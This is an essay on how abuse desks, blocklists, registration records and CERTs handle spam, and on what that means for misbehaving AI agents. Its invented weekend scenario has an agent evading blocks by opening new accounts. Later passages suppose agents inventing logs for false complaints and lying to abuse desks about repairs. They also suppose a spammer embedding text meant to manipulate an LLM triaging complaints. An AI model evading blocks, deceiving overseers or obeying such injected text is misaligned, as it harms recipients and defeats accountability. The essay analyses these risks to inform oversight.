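# Abuse desks, blocklists and CERTs as models for handling misbehaving AI agents

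## Who stands between an abuser and a victim on the internet

Abuse handling means stopping harm that reaches people over the internet from machines they do not control, such as spam, fraud, break-in attempts and floods of junk traffic. No single body does this for the whole internet. Network operators have built a set of institutions for it, piece by piece, since the late 1980s. Abuse desks take complaints about a network's customers, and public registration records help a complainant find the right desk. Shared blocklists, which appeared in the 1990s, let many mail servers refuse the same senders. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the first of which dates from 1988, pass reports of security incidents to people who can act on them. In a coordinated takedown, companies and police forces together remove the machines and domain names that a criminal group depends on.

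AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent can misbehave on many services at once, and most of them have never dealt with whoever started it. Whether the older institutions would work on agents depends first on which parties could stop an agent and what each of them knows. Spam is a good place to start, because engineers have spent decades working out which parties can stop it.

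### One message, from a rented server to an inbox

Suppose a spammer who wants to advertise pills rents a server from a hosting provider, a company that rents out machines in its data centres. The provider gives the server an IP address, a number such as 192.0.2.10 that other machines use to reach it. The provider can switch the server off. It also has a record of the customer's name, email address and means of payment, any of which may be false.

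The address belongs to a network, which here means a set of machines and addresses managed by one operator. The operator announces to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, the neighbours pass the announcements on, and networks use them to direct traffic. About 77,900 networks took part in January 2026, according to *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from APNIC, the body that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. About 11,400 of them carried traffic for other networks. A big hosting provider usually operates its own network. Amazon's main network, for example, announced about 155 million addresses at the end of 2025, close to 5% of the total. A small provider may buy its connection from another company, which can then also cut the spammer off by refusing to carry traffic from that address or, more drastically, from the whole hosting provider.

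Next the spammer needs a domain, a name such as example.com. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's shared directory, translates domains into IP addresses. A registrar sells the name under a contract with the customer, and a registry keeps the master record of all names with a given ending, such as .com. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the naming system, accredits more than two thousand registrars (ICANN, *The Domain Name Registration Process*, 2023). Around 400 million domains existed in mid-2026 (Verisign, *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations*, 2026). If the registrar or the registry suspends the spammer's domain, the link in the message stops working, but the server can carry on sending under another name.

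To send the mail, the spammer's server looks up the recipient's domain in the DNS, finds the machine that accepts its mail, and connects to it. The spammer's server states a sender and one or more recipients, then transmits the text. The receiving server answers each command, and once it has accepted the message it must either deliver it or report the failure. Klensin (2008) concedes in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the standard that defines these steps, that even a fairly casual user can make a message appear to come from someone else. The connecting server's IP address is therefore better evidence of where the message came from than the stated sender, because the receiving server has to send its replies to that address.

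The last party is the receiving mail provider, which runs that server and can refuse the message. Klensin treats it as well established that a site may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to it, but warns against refusing too freely. If sites do, people can no longer count on email to reach everyone, which is much of its value.

Many spammers gave up on this simple arrangement as defenders closed badly configured mail relays and blocklisted the addresses of known senders. They moved to other means of delivery, above all the botnet, a set of compromised machines under a single controller. The owners of these machines don't know they are sending spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced one such message, an advertisement for Viagra that a botnet called Grum delivered on 27 October 2010. Someone had registered the domain in its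 link nine days earlier. The domain's DNS server was in China, and the website was hosted in Brazil. The shop belonged to a sales programme based in Russia. Its payment page loaded from an address in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from a supplier in Chennai.

Any of those parties could have stopped the sale, but a spammer can replace some of them far more easily than others. When the researchers bought from such sites, they found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software. The party best placed to stop an abuser may therefore be one that never handles the victim's email.

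### No common authority

The person who received the Grum message could see the harm and delete the message. Only strangers could do anything more to stop it, and most of them were companies in other countries that had no contract with the recipient and no particular reason to listen.

No single authority oversees these companies either. ICANN SSAC's *SSAC Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling* (2021), written by the committee that advises ICANN on security, starts from the premise that no authority has jurisdiction over all the actors involved. It counts hundreds of thousands of independent service providers and sums up their attitude in the operators' own phrase, "my network, my rules". Even ICANN lists spam among the problems it is not responsible for, in *Domain Name Industry*, its guide for people who hold domains.

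Early defenders of this arrangement thought it sensible. Van Bokkelen (1990), in *Responsibilities of Host and Network Managers*, wrote down what had until then been the internet's "oral tradition". Decentralised management was cheap and suited varied local needs, and Van Bokkelen saw no prospect of a single central provider that century. Instead, each network had duties to the others. Its managers had to be reachable by email and telephone, and they needed the power to disconnect any machine that misbehaved. If a network would not deal with its own trouble, the others would, as a last resort, stop exchanging traffic with it. Van Bokkelen expected that disconnecting an intruder would give managers only a day or an hour to close the hole the intruder had used.

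Victims have no authority to appeal to, so they have to choose whom to ask for help, which can be difficult. *Sources of Abuse Contact Information for Abuse Handlers* (Kaplan, Kühne and Teuschel, 2016) describes someone who finds a hacked web page and reasonably complains to the domain holder. More hacked pages then turn up in the same block of addresses. The fault therefore probably lies with the hosting provider's server, and the domain holder is also a victim.

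ICANN SSAC offers a rule of thumb for such cases. A complaint should go to the company that sold the service if the abuser bought it, or to the service's rightful user or provider if the abuser broke into it. For a domain, the committee would have the registrar act first and the registry only if the registrar fails, because a registry generally has no contract with the domain's holder. Seven members dissented, arguing that the registry can and should act first when a criminal has registered a domain to commit fraud. They pointed to registries that suspend hundreds of thousands of such names a year without real trouble. The dispute comes down to whether the domain's holder is the abuser or another victim, which a complainant often cannot tell from outside.

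A receiving network can block a source within minutes on its own authority, but the source goes on harming everyone else, and the block also cuts off any innocent service at the same address. A takedown at the source ends the abuse for everyone, but it takes longer and depends on persuading a stranger to act.

### The same path with an agent on it

When an agent takes the spammer's place, all of these parties remain and some new ones join them. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, writes its instructions, supplies its passwords and pays its bills. The vendor is the company that hosts the model the agent calls and keeps an account for the operator. A platform is a service on which the agent acts, such as a code host or a shop. The receiving mail provider in the spam story was already a platform in this sense.

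To send an email, a program on the rented server first sends the vendor the operator's instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of the tools the agent may use. The model returns text containing a command, such as to send a certain message to a certain address. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. If the program sends the mail from the rented server, the recipient sees that server's IP address and the sending domain, as with any other spam, but nothing that points to the vendor. The vendor has logs of the calls, but few complaints will reach it because the people who might complain do not know it is involved.

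That describes a hosted agent, whose model runs on a vendor's systems. A self-hosted agent runs its model on machines its operator controls, so no vendor can see or refuse its calls.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities, so a complaint about one has to reach a responsible person or company. Often it doesn't, because some services can link an act only to a pseudonymous account. The paper also distinguishes a model from an agent instance, which is the model as set up for one particular user, with its own history and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently. A vendor that withdrew the whole model to stop one instance would cut off all its other customers, so it is more useful to be able to suspend the operator's account.

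ICANN SSAC drew up a table of whom to contact first about each kind of abuse and whom to try next. The registry comes after the registrar, and the network the mail came from comes after the email provider. But for an account on a major internet platform, the table lists the platform as the first contact and leaves the second blank.

Agents may also try to get around obstacles, which older spam software did not do. When a mail server refuses a message, an ordinary mailing program records the failure and moves on to the next address. An agent's program passes the refusal to the model, which is still under instructions to reach the customer and may propose opening another account.

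### One weekend, in two versions

A small firm sells scheduling software and uses an agent to find customers. The agent runs on a rented server and has a mail domain and accounts on a code host and a forum for small businesses. Its program is supposed to halt it after 200 messages a day, but at six on a Friday evening the message counter stops updating. By eight on Monday morning the agent has sent 40,000 unwanted messages, most of them emails and the rest posts and direct messages on the code host and the forum. Whenever a service blocks it, it opens a new account and continues.

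In version one, the agent is hosted and the firm operating it is careless. The agent calls a vendor's model, and the firm's accounts with the vendor, the hosting provider and the registrar are in its real name. Nobody at the firm reads complaints at the weekend, but anyone who reached the owner by phone could have stopped the abuse on Friday night.

In version two, the agent is self-hosted, with the model running on the rented server itself. The operator gave the hosting provider and the registrar false names, ignores all complaints, and will rent another server if it loses this one. The messages and the failed rule are the same as in version one. Both versions are invented, which keeps the facts fixed while the institution under test changes.

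| Party | What it can switch off | What it knows in version one | What it knows in version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The whole agent | Nothing until Monday | Everything, and it stays silent |
| Vendor | The agent's access to the model | The firm's account and the logged calls | There is no vendor |
| Hosting provider | The server | The firm's name and payment details | A false name and a payment that cleared |
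| Network operator | Traffic to and from the server | Which hosting provider uses the address | The same |
| Registrar | The mail domain | The firm's contact details | False contact details |
| Receiving mail provider | Delivery to its own users | The sending address and domain | The same |
| Code host and forum | Accounts on their own service | One account in the firm's name, then several in other names | Accounts in invented names only |

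Forty thousand messages in 62 hours is about eleven a minute. Levchenko and colleagues put the world's spam at tens of billions of messages a day in 2011, so every party in the table could easily overlook the weekend's messages or leave them until Monday. Version one resembles the misconfigured machines Van Bokkelen had in mind, whose managers would fix them once somebody phoned. Version two is closer to the professional spammer, except that a spammer has to think of the next evasion and this operator can leave that to the agent.

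How much an institution would have helped depends on three things. The first is whether it finds the right party, which is the firm in version one but may have to be the hosting provider in version two, because the operator can be traced only to a false name. The second is whether that party acts, and whether it does so on Saturday or on Tuesday. The third is whom the institution's mistakes harm. If a mail provider blocks a whole range of addresses to stop one server, it harms the hosting provider's other customers. If somebody mistakes a well-behaved agent for this one, the mistake harms the firm running that agent.

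## Abuse contacts and abuse desks

An outsider who wants a hosting provider to act against one of its customers usually starts with the provider's abuse contact, a published address for complaints about a network or domain. The staff and software that handle those complaints are its abuse desk. The complainant is asking the company to enforce its own rules against a paying customer, and the company is often free to decline. Some jurisdictions require hosts to evaluate the reports they receive (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026, *Tickets to Hide*), but a host can evaluate a report and still decide to do nothing.

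A legal notice carries more weight, because ignoring it can cost the company money. For example, a US provider that ignores a proper copyright notice risks losing its legal protection against claims over what its customers post. A police report goes to people who may be able to compel the company to hand over records. A security contact takes reports of weaknesses in the organisation's own systems, so it is the wrong address for a complaint about a customer's spam. These channels have been less distinct in the EU since February 2024. The Digital Services Act now sets a formal procedure for complaints about illegal content and requires priority for those from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities select.

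### Finding the address

*Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) set out standard names for an organisation's mailboxes, so that strangers could write to the right people without searching. Complaints about example.com's users go to abuse@example.com and security matters go to security@, while noc@ reaches the people who run the network and postmaster@ those who run the mail system. Whoever controls the domain also controls these mailboxes, so a complaint about a spammer who owns the domain goes to the spammer.

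A complainant who has only an IP address can use it to look up an abuse contact. Five regional registries hand out blocks of addresses and publish a record for each block, which anyone can read through WHOIS. In the database of RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, the record has separate fields for an administrative contact, a technical contact and an abuse contact. The abuse field holds a code, and searching for that code brings up a second record with the abuse mailbox.

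In April 2026, the network operator Randy Bush ran both lookups on one of Bush's own address blocks and posted the output to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). The abuse mailbox was blackhole@bogus.com, which suggests that complaints are discarded, because network engineers use "black hole" to mean a place where traffic disappears. But Bush told the list that the network, which does some active probing for research, gets one or two messages a month and answers them. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether a complaint would get an answer.

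### Reports that software can read

Mail operators used to send complaints in their own formats, and each recipient had to write software to interpret every format. *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) defined a common one, the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF). An ARF report has three parts. The first is an explanation for a human reader. The second contains labelled fields for software, three of which are compulsory: the type of report (such as abuse or fraud), the program that generated it and the version of the format. Optional fields can give the IP address that sent the message and the time it arrived. The third part is the offending email, or at least its full header, and the desk should look there first for evidence.

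Each report covers a single email, and operators should use the format only for email abuse and closely related problems. A forum that wants to complain about an agent's posts therefore has to do so in another format.

Feedback loops produce such reports in bulk. When a user presses "report spam", the mail provider immediately sends a report to the network or company the message came from. Falk (2011), in *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations*, stresses that nobody reviews the complaint first. "Spam" here means any message a recipient chooses to complain about, whatever the sender intended. If a sender ignores the reports, the mail provider may start blocking its mail without further warning.

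The network has to apply for this feed. A hosting provider that has never applied may receive no complaints, however many people press the button. The mail provider has to check that each applicant controls the addresses it claims, because spammers may apply too, hoping to collect the email addresses of people who complain. The feeds also differ between mail providers. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, lists Gmail's as aggregated and Yahoo's as specific to a domain.

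### One complaint at a hosting provider

Suppose an office manager gets an unwanted sales pitch from the scheduling firm's agent, looks up the sending IP address and writes to the hosting provider. The complaint joins a long queue. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017), a survey of more than 50 studies, says that an average-sized provider can easily receive thousands of reports a day. Software opens a ticket and often sends an automatic acknowledgement with the ticket's number.

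The desk then needs to group reports about the same event. Bijmans and colleagues had access to the seized records of a Dutch hosting company with a reputation for tolerating abuse. In one case, a single warning to a customer covered 1,575 automated spam reports from the same day. In another, a monitoring system sent the company the same report of an attack every 15 seconds.

Next the desk has to find the customer. IP addresses pass from one customer to another, so staff need to know who was using the address when the message was sent, and a complaint without a time may lead them to the wrong customer. A complaint without an address is even harder to match to a customer, and about 13% of the reports in the Dutch company's records mentioned none of its IP addresses. Even a correct match may identify only a reseller, which rents servers and rents them out to its own customers. One reseller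 told the company that it couldn't control every client.

Staff then check the evidence and decide how urgent the complaint is. For an email complaint, they want the full header, which shows the address that delivered the message. A screenshot of the text isn't enough. M3AAWG's guidelines for hosts put child sexual abuse material first and attacks in progress second. Spam ranks low, and unwanted comments on websites rank very low. The agent's emails and forum posts would therefore be near the bottom of the queue.

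If the complaint is valid, the desk forwards it to the customer, usually with a deadline. The Dutch company allowed six hours when Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, reported a server controlling a botnet. It allowed 12 to 24 hours for copyright complaints from lawyers and other complainants it took seriously. A customer whose server has been hacked may welcome the warning and fix the fault. If the customer does nothing, the provider can block the kind of traffic causing trouble, suspend the server or end the contract. Suspension also stops the customer's legitimate business. In nine years of records, the researchers found only four customers the company had permanently cut off for abuse, all for flooding other networks with traffic.

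### What complaints achieve

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether complaints get websites cleaned sooner, using sites that members of the public reported over two months in 2011 for spreading malware. They sent a detailed notice to the owners and providers of some sites, a notice with little detail to those of others, and nothing to the rest. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

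Minimal notices worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source added nothing. An abuse desk has to find the fault before it can act on a complaint, and a notice that only makes an accusation doesn't help it do that. Without any complaint, 45% of the sites would have recovered anyway.

Another experiment, run from December 2014 to February 2015, tested whether it matters who complains. The researchers sampled 486 web addresses on sites that the Asprox botnet had compromised. They left some alone as a control group. For the others, they wrote to the hosting providers and site owners as either an individual researcher, a university or an established anti-malware organisation.

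In the first wave of infections, 35% of the control sites were clean after 16 days, compared with 70% of those reported by the individual researcher, 65% by the university and 81% by the anti-malware organisation. With only about 20 sites per sender, the differences between the three senders were not statistically significant. A second wave was larger, and its infections were harder for a provider to verify. In that wave, the share of clean sites was 26% in the control group and 49%, 44% and 48% for the three senders, in the same order. Sending a notice clearly helped, but the sender's reputation seems to have added little.

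In both experiments, many of the people responsible for the sites were victims themselves and had good reason to clean up. The Dutch company's records show how an abuse desk responds to complaints when many of its customers cause trouble on purpose. They cover 1.3 million complaints from August 2011 to September 2020, when Dutch investigators raided the company. Only 2.6% of the complaints led to a warning to the customer.

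| Kind of abuse | Priority in M3AAWG's guidelines | Complaints | Share leading to a warning | Median hours to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 |
| Botnet controllers and traffic floods | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 |
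| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 |
| Copyright and trademarks | Depends on the country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 |

Copyright complaints make up three quarters of the total, and without them the overall rate rises to nearly 10%. These figures count warnings, so they are an upper limit on how often complaints led to a fix. They also come from one company, which the researchers could study only because it was under criminal investigation, and a better-run host would presumably do better.

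This company's response depended heavily on who complained. It sent a warning for 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports, while individuals were often easy to ignore. Unlike any of the senders in the Asprox experiment, Spamhaus could blocklist the company's whole network, and at one point it did. That may explain why the two results appear to conflict. Netcraft, a firm that gets phishing sites taken down, succeeded with 72% of its phishing reports. Its staff check each case carefully, supply the details and monitor the page afterwards. So a complainant can get results through leverage or careful evidence, though records of this kind cannot show how much each contributed.

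A larger experiment at Virginia Tech may settle some of this. Li (2026) described it to NANOG's members in April 2026, in *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements*, but announced no results at that point. The study combines decoy machines with a randomised trial of several thousand reports, which compares different recipients, registries, kinds of network and ways of following up. A parallel survey of abuse desks covers how staff sort reports and which evidence they find useful.

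### Floods, dead mailboxes and web forms

The most common complaint from people who run abuse desks is that software sends them useless reports. In November 2024, Pierre Bourdon asked NANOG's members to ignore reports from a company that complained to the registered holder of any address that appeared to try one particular port on its network. The company's evidence was the opening packet of a connection. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can forge the source address on that packet because, unlike a mail server, they don't need the reply. Many complaints went to people who had sent nothing, and Bourdon had to explain this to one provider after another under threat of suspension.

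Corallo (2024), replying to Bourdon, blamed such senders for making abuse contacts "increasingly useless". Corallo asked automated reporters for more information and discarded all further mail from those who never answered, so that real complaints could get attention.

The Dutch company's records confirm that volume is a problem. At least 57,562 of the complaints it received came from Fail2Ban, a program that can email a network automatically after a few failed logins, and few of them led to a warning. One of the company's mailboxes had a folder named "Ignore" with nearly 30,000 messages. Some of the failed logins were probably real attacks, but staff would have had to read thousands of near-identical emails to find the ones worth pursuing.

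In the thread Li opened, Tom Beecher said that any published abuse address attracts complaints from people who have misread a firewall log. Filtering them costs money, he said, and staff eventually check the mailbox rarely or never. One man had sent a former employer of Beecher's more than a million spam complaints over 15 years, copying Beecher although he no longer worked there. Izaac (2026) thought abuse addresses were mostly useless, and challenged Li to look up 100 random IP addresses and find anything close to a working contact.

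Others on the list had a different experience. Bush's small research network was not overwhelmed with abuse mail. Harry Hoffman, who had worked at several universities, said that their security teams answered abuse mail and that some companies responded very well to automated reports of phishing. These are practitioners' anecdotes, and nobody in the thread offered a count. The accounts would be consistent if large hosts and access providers receive the most abuse mail and small networks receive little.

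Some desks have replaced the mailbox with a web form. Ramasubramanian (2026) contributed to an August 2026 thread on the mailing list of RIPE's security working group, which began with a complaint that fewer networks read their abuse mail and that "(bad) forms" are taking its place. A form can require an address and a time, and it keeps out simple scripts. But someone who reports abuse to fifty networks then has to fill in fifty different forms.

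The Dutch company had its own web portal for reports of child sexual abuse material, and 94% of the reports submitted there led to a prompt warning. The form itself may explain only part of this, because established hotlines used the portal and the company had probably built it under government pressure. One organisation, CyberTip, kept sending its reports by email and never switched to the portal, even though the company sent it more than 38,000 automatic replies asking it to do so.

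### Whether registries should test the address

A registry could at least check whether the abuse mailbox in its records works. LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, makes this a condition of using its services. In the August 2026 thread, Serge Droz linked to LACNIC's instructions, which tell members how to validate their abuse contact "to unblock access to MiLACNIC", its online portal. Droz said the requirement had not been a disaster for LACNIC or anyone else. Hank (2026) agreed that the solution was simple and already in use at a registry.

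Opponents of such rules think a registry should record who holds which addresses and leave the holders' conduct to others, because it is "not the internet police". Ramasubramanian quoted that phrase to attack it. Registries hand out addresses to bad actors with little or no verification, Ramasubramanian argued, and every other network then has to block them, so it would be better to refuse them the addresses in the first place.

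Validation tests also have a practical weakness. The Dutch company had working abuse mailboxes, sorted the mail into folders and sent automatic replies. It would almost certainly have passed a test, yet it took no action on 97% of complaints. A test shows that somebody can open a message from the registry, but not that anybody reads the other messages. When mail to a dead address bounces, the complainant at least knows to try elsewhere, whereas a mailbox that staff validate once and then neglect wastes the complainant's time.

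Compulsory validation would still be worthwhile where a network has let its contact lapse, since its managers may be willing to act once a complaint reaches them. It takes each holder little effort. It is unlikely to help with networks that receive complaints and ignore them, and it does not reduce the volume of complaints that makes staff stop reading them.

### The weekend's complaints

Most people who receive one of the scheduling agent's 40,000 messages will delete it or press a button to report it. The button in a mail program alerts the mail provider, which can see the sending address and start refusing its mail. The buttons on the code host and the forum alert those platforms' staff, who see a few accounts on their own service but not the emails. When they close an account, the agent opens another, which looks like a new case until somebody connects the two.

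A few recipients will write a complaint, and some will send it to abuse@ at the agent's mail domain. In version one, the careless firm owns that mailbox, and nobody reads it before Monday. In version two, the hostile operator owns it and learns which addresses have an attentive reader. Complainants who look up the domain's registration can write to the registrar, and those who look up the server's IP address will find the hosting provider. Probably nobody will contact the vendor in version one.

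The hosting provider's desk matters most because, in both versions, the agent's program runs on the provider's server and stops if the server does. But the desk is slow. If a good complaint arrives at 7 p.m. on Friday and the desk takes 34 hours to warn the customer, the median for spam at the Dutch company, the warning goes out at 5 a.m. on Sunday. If the customer then gets 24 hours to respond, suspension comes at 5 a.m. on Monday, three hours before the weekend's run would have ended anyway. By then the agent, at eleven messages a minute, has sent about 38,000 of its 40,000 messages.

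A phone call to the owner would have been quicker in version one. The Dutch company once asked a complainant to phone in urgent cases because its staff had noticed an email nine hours late. Some people who run automated systems make sure themselves that complaints are noticed promptly. In the interviews for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), one researcher who scans the internet described watching the abuse mailbox at weekends and over Christmas, and another had learned never to start a scan at a weekend. The scheduling firm could have followed either practice with very little effort.

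In version two the warning achieves nothing, and the operator can use the 24 hours to rent the next server. The desk cannot easily tell on Saturday which version it is dealing with, since in both a paying customer fails to answer. Immediate suspension would be right for both customers, but as a general rule it would let a single mistaken complaint take an innocent firm offline until someone at the provider looked into it.

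### When agents write the complaints

An agent that manages a company's inbox could also report abuse by looking up each sender, attaching the full header and writing to the right desk. Few office managers would take the time to do this. Vasek and Moore's results suggest that the extra detail would help. But detail has also been a rough sign that a person looked into the matter, and an agent can write an equally detailed complaint about a harmless message, inventing logs if necessary.

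Grouping complaints would also become harder. Fail2Ban's messages follow a template, so a desk can sort or discard them with one rule. If a thousand recipients' agents complained about the weekend's emails, each might describe them differently, and software that looks for matching subject lines would open a thousand tickets. Matching on the IP address would still work for the emails, but it would not help the forum, where the agent keeps changing accounts.

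False complaints were a danger before AI agents, but agents make them easier to produce. Shafranovich and colleagues warned in 2010 that an attacker could craft a report to make its recipient do something harmful, and they advised desks to verify where a report came from before responding automatically. A competitor of the scheduling firm could have an agent file convincing complaints from many addresses until the hosting provider suspended the firm's server. The operator in version two could have an agent reply to the desk, apologising after each warning and describing repairs that never happened. The Dutch company once told a reseller that it was ending their relationship because of attacks from its servers, but let the business continue after some argument.

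Desks that use language models to sort their queues also risk letting abusers manipulate the sorting, because an ARF report normally contains the abuser's message in full. A spammer could include a sentence meant to make the model classify the complaint as a mistake.

Corallo's method of asking for more information would not filter out an agent, because an agent would reply. A desk can check who is complaining and give priority to senders whose earlier reports proved accurate. This puts a fabricated complaint from a new address at the back of the queue, along with complaints from ordinary people reporting for the first time.

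## Registration records: WHOIS and proposals for agent registers

The organisation that hands out a name or number keeps a registration record of who holds it. Complainants use these records to find an abuse desk, and engineers use them to find a technical contact who can fix a faulty machine on a neighbouring network. Police officers and trademark lawyers need the owner's name. Investigators who have found one fraudulent domain want to find everything else the same customer has registered.

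A record can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. The engineer needs only a working mailbox, even if the record gives no name. A false name doesn't identify the fraudster who used it, but if they registered forty domains under that name, it still links those domains to each other.

### Address records and domain records

The record for a block of IP addresses names the organisation that received the block from a regional registry. This is usually a hosting or access provider, so the record leads to a company that can disconnect a server, but not to the customer using it. The record for a domain does include the holder's contact details, along with the registrar, the creation and expiry dates and the domain's DNS servers. But holders supply their own contact details, and a dishonest one can make them up.

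Address records contain false entries too. Massar (2022), in *What todo when a registrar doe snot respond to babuse*, a post to the mailing list of RIPE's anti-abuse working group, called WHOIS "mostly useless" for this reason. Massar would let networks that don't want to be found leave out their entries. Most of the remaining entries would then belong to people who want to hear about problems, and other networks could be suspicious of any network without an entry. This would help the engineer, but it would not identify anyone who prefers to hide.

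### How the names disappeared

WHOIS began as a directory for the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. In 1982 the network's administrators asked everyone who could send traffic over it to register a name, postal address, telephone number and mailbox. Most users worked for universities, contractors or the military, and whoever looked them up was probably a colleague. When the public began to buy domains in the 1990s, the same kind of record showed private individuals' home addresses to anyone in the world.

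Many domain holders paid to keep their contact details out of WHOIS. A privacy service replaces the customer's contact details with its own, and a proxy service registers the domain in its own name on the customer's behalf. The share of domains using such services rose from 20.1% in 2013 to about 29.2% in 2020, according to Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021).

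The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and ICANN responded with a policy that let registrars redact contact details in public records. By the time of the study, registrars and registries had done so for 57.3% of domains. Between redaction and the use of privacy and proxy services, WHOIS no longer identified the holders of 86.5% of domains.

Interisle also estimated that only around 11.5% of domains may belong to people whose data the GDPR protects, since the law does not cover companies' data. On that estimate, registrars redacted about five times as many domains as the law required. They had reason to be cautious, because they risk a fine if they publish a person's address by mistake and gain nothing by publishing a company's.

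NIS2, a newer EU cybersecurity law, changes this for Europe's country domains by requiring member states to ensure that non-personal registration data is published. The .de registry has shown companies' details since December 2025, according to *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten* in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief. For generic endings such as .com, ICANN still does not require registrars to distinguish companies from people.

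On 28 January 2025 ICANN replaced WHOIS with the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) for generic domains, according to WhoisFreaks, a company that sells registration data. RDAP returns labelled fields for software to process, rather than WHOIS's text for people to read. It also uses an encrypted connection and can show some requesters more than others.

The two systems should give the same answers but sometimes don't. *WHOIS Right?* (Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues, 2024) compared 164 million records for 55 million domains and found that 7.6% of the domains had conflicting data in important fields. One of these fields is the number that identifies the registrar, so automated complaints could go to the wrong company. The comparison tests only whether the two copies agree, so it would miss a false name that appears in both.

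### Asking for hidden data

Since November 2023, anyone with a legitimate interest has been able to request hidden registration data through ICANN's Registration Data Request Service. The service forwards a standard form to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose the data. In the first two years, according to ICANN (2026), users looked up more than 40,400 domains but submitted only about 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% of these and denied 55%. The rest led to partial disclosure or concerned data that was already public. Registrars take part voluntarily, and participants managed 51% of domains at the launch, 60% at the peak in February 2025 and 46% at the end of the two years.

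Some of the denied requests did not come from investigators. Tucows, a large registrar, left the service a month after the peak, complaining that 20% of the requests it was receiving by then were misdirected, often by domain holders who wanted help with their own accounts. The service could not redirect these requests and counted them as denied, as Domain Brief explains in *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt*. Tucows put the disclosure rate in its own request system at about 61% since 2018. The periods and counting methods differ, but the contrast suggests that the 26% figure understates how often registrars agree to a well-prepared request.

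Even a successful request can take too long or fail to reveal who is behind a domain. Registrars normally have up to 30 days to respond, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. The GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, notes in its *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) that registrars also have no duty to reveal the customer behind a privacy or proxy service. An investigator may wait a month for the name of a proxy company and then have to ask again elsewhere. Redaction also sometimes made it harder to reach a technical contact. Interisle's *Domain Name Registration*, a study from about a year and a half after ICANN introduced its redaction policy, found that some registrars prevented people from contacting domain holders at all.

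ICANN's community drew up 18 recommendations for a permanent system in 2020, but in March 2026 the board declined to adopt them as they stood. The board's chair, Sinha (2026), wrote that a revised version should require registrars to take part, extend requests to their affiliated privacy and proxy services, set deadlines for urgent requests, and verify that people who say they are police really are. In the meantime, the existing service will run until November 2027.

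In May 2026 ICANN adopted a 24-hour deadline for responding to urgent police requests for domain registration data, which cover threats to life, serious injury, critical infrastructure and child exploitation. It cannot enforce the deadline until it has a way to authenticate officers. A test due to begin in December 2026 will examine whether the FBI's and INTERPOL's existing log-in systems can authenticate them, according to CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems for Domain Registration Data*. The test will not involve real requests, and authenticated officers will still have no automatic right to the data.

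None of this lets investigators link domains again. A requester has to name a domain, so the service cannot help anyone find domains they do not already know about. Rules that GNSO is drafting would leave that search to registrars. A registrar that confirms abuse of one domain would have to examine others from the same customer or account, as Domain Brief describes in *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. This would make some linking possible again without publishing anyone's name, but an abuser could avoid it by spreading domains across several registrars. The governments that advise ICANN therefore also want registrars to share information with each other.

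### The case for hiding the holder

Public registration records expose honest people most. A fraudster can enter a false name and replace the domain if the registrar objects, but a journalist who does the same may lose a site that readers rely on. A name and home address may be all an attacker needs to harm someone who writes about a violent government. The slides *Access to Domain Name Registrant Private Data*, from ICANN's June 2026 meeting, list persecution, deportation and arrest among the possible consequences. Registration data can also reveal who belongs to an opposition group. These harms may be irreversible, because nobody can take back an address once someone has copied it.

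Limiting access to the police solves only part of the problem, because some dissidents are hiding from the police and criminals impersonate officers. According to the slides, hackers obtained real users' data from Apple, Meta and Discord in 2021 by forging emergency requests. Urgent requests are especially risky because they leave little time for checks. The slides propose that registrars ask whether a disclosure is lawful, necessary and proportionate even after confirming the requester's identity. They also include the police's objection that in urgent cases such delays mean evidence is lost or a suspect disappears.

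Much of this conflict comes from using one record for all three jobs, when only identification requires the holder's name. An engineer can reach a holder through a forwarding address, and an investigator could link domains through a fixed code for each customer. But a public code would carry some of the same danger, because anyone who had identified the owner of one dissident site could use it to find the owner's other sites.

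### An ID for each agent

An AI agent can start sending messages without any equivalent of a domain registration. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that an agent would present to the services it uses. The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which can be any information useful to those services. The paper suggests that vendors, which it calls deployers, start with three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. It would add the user's name only where the stakes are high, such as for an agent connected to critical infrastructure.

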